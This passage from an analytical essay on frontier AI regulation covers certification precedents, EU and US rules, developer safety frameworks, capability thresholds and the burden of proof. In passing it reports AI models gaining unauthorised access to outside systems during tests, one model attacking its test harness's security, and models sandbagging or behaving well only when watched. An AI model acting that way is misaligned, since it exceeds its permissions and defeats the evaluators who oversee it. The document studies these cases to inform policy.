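Littlewood and Strigini thought this approach did not inspire confidence. They paraphrased the position behind DO-178B as saying that a very low failure probability is required, nobody can prove it in practice, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers called this a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini also predicted that extreme targets with inadequate justification would spread to other industries, and by 2011 they thought this had happened. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail at most once in ten million demands. For a newer reactor proposed in Britain, the limit was one in a billion.

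They did not object to good practice, but complained that engineers had collected little hard evidence of how much it helps. They also distinguished two claims that standards tend to conflate. Careful work makes a program more likely to contain no faults, but it provides much less evidence about how often a program with a fault will fail.

Some defenders of DO-178B used the infeasibility argument to support it, saying that RTCA was right not to ask for a failure rate of one in a billion, since nobody can demonstrate it. Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the idea of a failure rate for most software, because software does not corrode or wear out and may contain a fault despite a perfect record. In one of their examples, a counter works correctly 65,535 times and then returns to zero, so the program fails on the next run. Opponents reply that nobody knows when the input that triggers a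 fault will occur, and that probability is the normal way to express such uncertainty.

Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody can choose between two sets of practices without asking which would lead to fewer accidents. They are right, and the same applies to AI. A regulator that prescribes one kind of test over another is assuming that the chosen test will reduce risk more, even if the rule contains no number.

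Airliners have relied on flight software since the 1980s, and fatal crashes that investigators traced to code departing from its requirements are extremely rare, if any have occurred. Defenders of prescribed processes can cite this record, but it does not verify the target failure rate. To be 95% confident of a rate below one in a billion per hour, an observer needs about three billion hours without a failure. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, that takes 200 years. The record also does not show how much of the safety is due to DO-178, because the same aircraft have backup systems and trained pilots, the industry investigates its crashes, and there is no comparable fleet without the standard.

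Checking code against its requirements cannot correct a bad requirement or a hazard graded too low. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, exposed this gap in the process. Flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The software did what its requirements specified, but Boeing's safety analysis had not graded an unintended activation as catastrophic.

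The European Union Aviation Safety Agency does not rely on process alone for the most critical functions. According to Daniels and Tudor, it will not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared error that disables all flight controls. It promotes separately written software as an additional defence, though the FAA takes a different view.

Compliance with DO-178 is easy to inspect because a certifier can trace a flight program's written requirements into its code. A frontier language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and no inspector can trace any of them back to a requirement. Process rules for AI therefore deal mostly with what surrounds the model: the risk assessments, tests, safeguards and security, and how the company makes decisions.

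### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models. By default, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that every frontier model exceeded at the time, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as both a voluntary tool and a minimum standard of practice. A company that does not sign it must meet the Act's obligations in some other way.

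A signatory writes a framework that explains how it identifies risks, which risks it will accept and what safeguards it will use. The signatory must repeat the risk assessment at least every 12 months, according to the law firm BCLP. Before putting a model on the market, it must also send a report on that model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules.

The decision to release depends on criteria the company set in advance. According to Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, the company compares each risk with predefined tiers and works out how far its safeguards reduce that risk. It then sets a safety margin to allow for gaps in its tests and for people getting around the safeguards.

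Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous if it can complete 80% of a set of tasks involved in planning a biological attack. Its tests show 60%, but earlier tests have understated a model's ability by up to 15 percentage points. The company should treat the model as if it scored 75%, five points below the limit. An inspector can check these figures against the test records. But the company chose the 80% limit, and the calculation doesn't show what probability of catastrophe that limit corresponds to.

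The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models may prove more useful than the fines, because it lets the Commission check a company's report against the model.

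### California and the states that followed

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, leaves more to the developer. It aims to prevent "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than mass death. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

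An earlier version of SB 53 provided for independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the provision. ARI's policy brief *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion.

SB 53 may produce fewer whistleblower tips than its supporters hoped. Late amendments narrowed the group of employees it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have less protection.

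Newsom has since signed two laws that could help fill the gap. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that one sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. The other creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes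 faster than detailed rules can.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

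The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that problems get fixed.

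According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor's task under the accord is to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could do that without assessing whether the controls are good enough. The findings go to the company's own board, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring them.

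The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by that date. But the audits themselves have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord mentions that its measures might later become law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

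### What developers have committed to

The EU's code and the state laws both depend on frameworks that the developers write themselves, so the quality of those frameworks matters greatly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, took 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard). A firm commitment earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

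| Area | Median score | Highest-scoring company | Score if one company adopted every best practice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows that companies could do much better by copying one another, especially in governance. They would still do worst at analysing and evaluating risks, probably because no company has a good method to copy.

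Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Several describe the outcomes they want to avoid. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company, including OpenAI, says what probability of such harm it would accept, so an auditor cannot determine whether a company has exceeded its own tolerance. No company scored above 10% on setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. The lack of these targets is harder to excuse than the lack of an accepted probability, because testers can measure such a success rate.

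The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks also allowed each company to consider its competitors' practices when deciding how strong its own safeguards must be, which leaves room to weaken them. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's system adds to the risk others already pose. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, the extra risk from a second one may be small. Each company could fully comply with its framework while the total risk rose.

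These scores have limitations. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A company could also score well for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's scores apply to its May 2025 framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

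### Compliance on paper

The main objection to process rules is that a company can satisfy all of them without lowering the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for instance, provided for an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the company ran its tests on schedule, but would not have to say whether the tests were any good.

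Penalties for breaking a framework may make frameworks worse. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. A company's lawyers have reason to keep it unclear, since a vague commitment is hard to violate. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific limits on capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability. This happened before SB 53 became law, so fear of a fine under that law was not the reason, but it shows how easily a developer can drop a commitment that has become inconvenient. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million, compared with the $200 million safeguard in the earlier ALARP example.

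Supporters of SB 53 reply that its main purpose is to produce evidence. Brookings describes California as choosing disclosure over limits on capabilities, believing this will create the information future policy needs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops the argument. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers public bodies to check what they say. The idea, and the phrase "trust but verify", come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

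Some evidence supports this reply. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. The September accord included a commitment to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino links the commitment's wording to these disclosures. Regulators can thus use incident reports to identify kinds of failure they should address, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

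Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the checking is still underdeveloped. California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies, and it must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It has not yet worked out how to deal with AI that fully automates AI research. The state also still has to decide how detailed a framework must be, which will largely determine whether companies can comply by writing a vague one.

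Evidence will not accumulate unless someone records it. Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody in the software industry was recording, for example, how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. They warned against falling back on "compliance-based schemes" that give companies little incentive to learn.

An AI regulator could avoid that mistake by keeping every safety report that developers submit and recording which claims later prove false. If 10 out of 200 reports turned out to contain a serious error, that would suggest about a 5% chance that the next safety argument is flawed, rather than the 1% assumed in the earlier calculation. If the yearly risk under a flawed argument were 5%, as in that calculation, the possibility of error alone would contribute 0.25% a year, 25 times the limit of one in ten thousand. The regulator would still have to guess the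 risk under a flawed argument, but it would have measured the chance of a flaw. This would work only if developers made claims precise enough to be proved wrong, and few of the frameworks that SaferAI scored contain such claims.

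## Fixed limits on what a model can do

A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers required safeguards or a prohibition once a model has it. A regulator who adopts one has to determine whether a model can, for example, guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, rather than how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Testers can investigate such an ability in weeks or months. Developers already set such thresholds in their own frameworks, and a regulator could set them for all developers.

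### From a tolerable risk to a testable ability

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a limit on risk to help set the limit on capability. Someone first chooses how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm, and look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. They also work out which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit. Evaluators then only have to test whether the AI model has reached that level of capability and check the safeguards.

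Suppose, using invented figures for biological weapons, that the limit is one in ten thousand a year, five groups a year try to make a pandemic virus, and 2% of the groups that succeed cause a catastrophe. If an AI model raises each group's chance of success by s, it adds about 5 × s × 0.02, or 0.1s, to the yearly risk. The added risk reaches the limit when s is one in a thousand. The analysts would then have to judge what test result corresponds to that much help, which might be beginners completing half the steps of a laboratory exercise with the model's assistance. If a filter kept nine groups in ten from getting any help, s for the remaining groups could rise to one in a hundred before the added risk exceeded the limit.

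The risk model used to set the limit still contains a number that nobody can verify. If fifty groups a year are trying, the tolerable value of s falls to one in ten thousand, and the limit on the laboratory exercise should be much stricter. An inspector can confirm that beginners completed 40% of the steps, but not that 50% was the right limit.

Moving the guess into the risk model is still an improvement, because analysts make it once, before anyone knows how a particular model will score, and outsiders can argue about it. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable.

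Leaving out the estimate altogether is worse. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It can also make thresholds inconsistent, so that a company could unknowingly tolerate ten times as much risk from hacking as from biology. Thresholds also need revising from time to time, even if models do not improve, because attackers and defences change.

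### Filters, triggers and prohibitions

A compute threshold is the easiest limit to check. It is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can forecast before training starts. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶. But computation is only loosely related to ability, which is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute thresholds to identify models that deserve scrutiny, but not to decide whether a company may release them.

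Compute thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to train more efficiently. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with a ninth of that computation after two years, well below the EU's threshold. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks such gains, more than additional computation, account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

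Most capability thresholds trigger additional requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. If a model reaches "High", the company must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If it reaches "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This makes sense because a sufficiently capable model could do damage from inside the company.

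A threshold can also be used to prohibit systems that exceed it. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that several speakers at The Curve, a conference for AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders, had suggested limiting how intelligent a future system may become. Depending on where the limit was set, this could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. Other versions would restrict the use of frontier models in AI research, or cap the number of copies of itself a system may run.

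When crossing a capability threshold triggers a requirement for safeguards, the regulator must also judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is usually harder than judging whether the model has crossed the threshold. Prohibiting models above the threshold avoids that second judgment, but a misplaced threshold then does much more damage, either by blocking a harmless model or by allowing a dangerous one without safeguards.

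### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was an early attempt by a company to make specific model abilities trigger stricter safety measures. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were of little more use to an attacker than a search engine. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic then had to apply stricter security and stronger safeguards. Anthropic left level 4 to be defined later.

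The word "substantially" proved hard to test. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the level 3 safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule that out. When the company replaced the policy in February 2026, it said that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low. Passing them did not show that the risk was high, because someone who knows the biology may still fail in the laboratory. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ends, developers have more powerful models.

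The thresholds worked well while models were far below them, but once models came close and the results began to matter, it was no longer clear whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic could respond by applying the safeguards early. A regulator enforcing a prohibition would find the uncertainty harder to handle. If it banned every model that it could not show to be below the threshold, it would in effect put the burden of proof on developers. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly accepts that burden by calling for a "strong argument" that risk is low, although it also drops the company's earlier commitment to pause.

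### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had a clearer result in 2026 because its threshold described something testers could watch a model do. Under its framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

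In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. It had rated all its earlier models High at most. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. One was the early evidence about Astra. The other was an incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test.

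OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold, the first model to do so. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Through the browser, it took over a computer that had only opened a web file, and on the operating system, it gained full control from an ordinary user's account.

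The finding was one of several reasons OpenAI changed what it did. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. It delayed parts of Astra's release while it tested safeguards, and gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

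OpenAI then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to talk it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of attempts still succeeded. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including filters and bans on users. Still, the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, and OpenAI judged for itself that the rate was high enough.

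OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, as a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never did. But even 300 tests without an attack would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of an attack is below about 1% per test, and only in situations like the ones tested.

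### What a capability test can establish

The evidence about Astra is convincing because one working attack on a hardened browser proves that the model can produce one. A hundred failures would have shown only that those testers did not get the model to produce an attack with the tools and computing time they had. Testing is therefore better suited to showing that a model is over the limit than to certifying that it is under it, which a regulator needs to do before approving the model.

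Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task when asked plainly but manage it with better instructions, software tools, further training or a hundred attempts. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early comment on that framework, thezvi argued that no team, however skilled, can find everything that internet users will find once a model is public. Thresholds therefore have to assume that others will get further than the testers did. Testers also have to choose the right version of the model. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking with the looser access that it plans for approved security professionals. This was sensible because testing with every safeguard switched on would have made the model look weaker than it is.

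A model that recognises a test may also deliberately perform worse to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Trying harder helps testers find an ability that the model has merely failed to show, but may not help if the model is concealing it.

Errors in the other direction are possible too. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have been partly due to memory, which is why OpenAI built a second test. The threshold is also defined in terms of "many" critical systems, while the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. The conclusion is probably right, but it required judgement, and a company with more to lose from a Critical rating could have judged differently.

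### Margins and early warnings

Policies usually make up for weak tests by requiring action before a model reaches the real limit. The EU's code of practice applies a safety margin to the score. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a buffer in training. The company was to test again whenever effective computation (computation adjusted for gains in efficiency) had grown fourfold, and to set the warning level low enough that even sixfold growth would not take a model past the real limit. Google DeepMind's framework uses tests meant to give warning some time before a model becomes dangerous.

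The necessary margin depends on how fast models improve between tests. METR measures an AI agent's ability by how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. That length now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. A regulator that tests once a year and wants to stop models before they can do tasks of forty working days would have to act when they reach about four days. With quarterly tests, it could wait until they reach about twenty-two days.

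So frequent testing is valuable, and the yearly cycle that the EU's code allows as a minimum looks too slow for any model close to a limit. But the calculation assumes that the ability grows smoothly. KIberblick also reports that when OpenAI switched to one of its newer models, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a single chat thread. A margin based on last year's trend gives little protection against a jump like that. A much wider margin would catch many harmless models, and developers would soon ask for exemptions.

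### The problem of definition

Hacking is a good subject for a threshold because an attack either works or doesn't. Recursive self-improvement, the ability that worries many researchers most, is much harder to define. Roughly, it means AI systems developing better AI systems, which then develop better ones still. It could make every other threshold obsolete within months.

OpenAI has used "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. In its policy blueprint, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company saw early signs of it in current systems, meaning that AI already speeds up AI development. Elsewhere OpenAI writes of "fully autonomous" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently develop one generation after another. A ban in the first sense would outlaw what every leading developer does today, while a ban in the second might not apply until people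 no longer had a role in the process.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is unsure what a ban would prohibit unless it is clear whether intermediate cases count, such as a coding agent that improves part of the training software, or one that also runs the experiments and picks the best result. He finds it more practical to require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor, though he doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough.

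One way to avoid having to define a capability precisely is to measure its effect. Anthropic's 2026 policy defines automated AI research partly by a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is higher, at five times the usual pace for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this comes far too late. At that pace, seven months would bring nearly three years of progress before the threshold applied. The post also complains that OpenAI has not said what counts as a generation of improvement or how long "several months" is, and that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluator.

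Anthropic's factor of two would give an earlier warning, but it has the same measurement problem. Narayanan, a computer scientist, points out that individual productivity is easy to see, while real progress becomes clear only in retrospect. He notes that companies now have AI write nearly all their code, and that the benefits to users remain uncertain. A developer could honestly report that its researchers work twice as fast and still not know whether the field is progressing any faster.

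The LessWrong post proposes replacing the speed test with a fixed limit. Developers would halt once an independent body found that a model could handle two-month tasks on METR's measure. An inspector could apply that rule, but it covers only the length of tasks, and a model might handle long tasks without being able to run a research programme. Narayanan suggests monitoring the research process instead. He expects people to remain essential for the parts of research that are hard to specify, and sees the danger in a closed loop that no longer includes them. He thinks regulating that loop is more tractable than limiting computation, superintelligence or harm. An inspector could at least check who approves each experiment and training run, though a person who approved everything the AI proposed would satisfy the rule without controlling much.

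### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, made the technical case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, made the political case. They argued for changing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards to pass each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

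Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability qᵢ to the i-th token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) ÷ N

A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal computer code and, for the first time, published the results. The third column below converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the right tokens.

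| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
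| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it has stayed usable for years, whereas models soon reach the top score on most tests of particular skills. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects further abilities that would change the field to appear somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70 on this measure, but does not know what they will be.

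In the method that Koessler and colleagues describe, analysts start with a harm and work back to the ability that would cause it. The trouble with a score limit of 0.70 is that it was not derived this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because it describes the base model, before developers train it to reason at length and use tools. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and could do far more. A cap slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly three years of progress. The same figures cast doubt on any threshold defined by a doubling in the rate of progress, since by this measure the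 rate was close to zero for most of that time.

Even for a base model, a better (lower) perplexity does not necessarily mean more accurate answers. Suppose each token has two possible values. A model that always gives the right value a probability of 60% has a log-perplexity of 0.51, and its first choice is always correct. Another model gives the right value a probability of 99% for nine tokens in ten and 40% for the rest. Its first choice is wrong for a tenth of tokens, but its log-perplexity is only 0.10. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, analyses this trade-off between confidence and accuracy in general terms.

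KIberblick reports that Pachocki concedes several of the weaknesses. Each company measures on its own data, so OpenAI's scores cannot be compared with Anthropic's or Google's. Nobody knows how low the score can go either, and near the minimum a tiny improvement might correspond to a large gain in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be partly an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data.

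An independent body could fix some of these problems by keeping a secret collection of text and scoring every company's base models on it, adjusting for the different ways they divide text into tokens. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. It would probably work best in place of training computation, as an early filter for choosing which models to test hard. OpenAI does not propose relying on perplexity alone. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) quotes Pachocki's call for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

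A larger gap is that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc (2026) observed in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Constantin found that Altman and Brockman did not say where it should be either, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

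That criticism is fair to the text but too harsh on the principle. A limit that moves only when developers have shown that their safeguards work would be a real constraint if someone else judged whether they had shown it. Under OpenAI's plan, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a new monitoring method to succeed the current one, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. Neither he nor Altman and Brockman say how good the new method would have to be, or what evidence a developer would have to produce.

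## Making developers prove safety

OpenAI's plan for successive limits does not specify who must show that the safeguards are good enough, or how convincingly. In law, the burden of proof determines which side loses when neither can prove its claim, and the standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. The evidence in an ordinary dispute usually favours one side, so the burden seldom settles the outcome. But neither a developer nor a regulator can show whether a model's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe is above or below one in ten thousand, so whichever has the burden will probably lose.

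### Four ways to set the rule

Suppose a regulator has studied all the evidence and thinks there is a 60% chance that a model meets the limit. If the developer has to prove that the model meets the limit, it may release the model under a "more likely than not" standard but not under a 95% standard. If the regulator has to prove that the model exceeds the limit, the developer may release it under either standard, because the regulator is only 40% sure that it does.

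More generally, who has the burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is stricter. If the standard is q, a developer with the burden succeeds when the probability that its model meets the limit is at least q, while a regulator with the burden can stop the model only when that probability is 1 − q or less. Between those two values, the outcome depends only on who has the burden. That range is very narrow when the standard is just above 50%, but at 95% it runs from 5% to 95%, which probably includes every frontier model.

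A law can also let a regulator act even when danger is less likely than not, for example if there are reasonable grounds for concern. The table shows what happens under each combination when the evidence is poor.

| | Weak standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator must show danger | The regulator can stop a model on a credible suspicion, so the outcome depends on how cautious the regulator is | Models stay in use until there is strong proof of danger, which may arrive only with the catastrophe |
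| Developer must show safety | A plausible report is enough, and approval becomes a formality | No developer can pass, and the rule becomes a ban |

The burden of proof matters even when the threshold is the same, because whoever bears it has to produce the evidence. A regulator who may stop a model if the chance that it is unsafe is just over 5% applies the same threshold as one who may demand 95% confidence that it is safe. But if nobody runs any tests, the model stays on the market when the regulator has the burden and off it when the developer does.

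American chemicals law shows that a regulator held to a strict standard can struggle to restrict even a known hazard. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses of asbestos, which scientists had known for decades causes cancer. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate.

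A weak standard of proof for developers also allows a lot of risk. If developers only have to show that a model is more likely than not to meet the limit of one in ten thousand, a model with a 60% chance of meeting it and a 40% chance of having a yearly risk of 1% would pass. The average risk from that model is at least 0.4% a year, or forty times the limit.

### Arguments for putting the burden on developers

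In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to present positive evidence of safety, not just an absence of clear evidence of danger. Regulators would list the kinds of risk and set a limit on the probability of each. In the paper's illustrative table, the limit is one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, and one in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. The table gives no period for these probabilities, although one in 100,000 per year is a very different limit from one in 100,000 per model.

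The paper is more useful on what evidence a developer could submit. Besides a model's behaviour in tests, regulators could consider how the developer trained it and what researchers can learn from its internal workings. In one proposed test, some models in a group follow instructions only when they infer that someone is paying attention. The developer has to identify them from their internals, using only cases where all the models behave alike. Because the testers know which models these are, an inspector could score the result. But classifying all of 100 models correctly would show, with 95% confidence, only that the developer's error rate is below about 3%. Models that testers made deceptive on purpose may also be easier to spot than one that became deceptive by accident.

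Wasil and his co-authors acknowledged that research on model internals could not yet meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. They also want regulators to consider a company's security, safety culture and emergency plans, which are easier to inspect.

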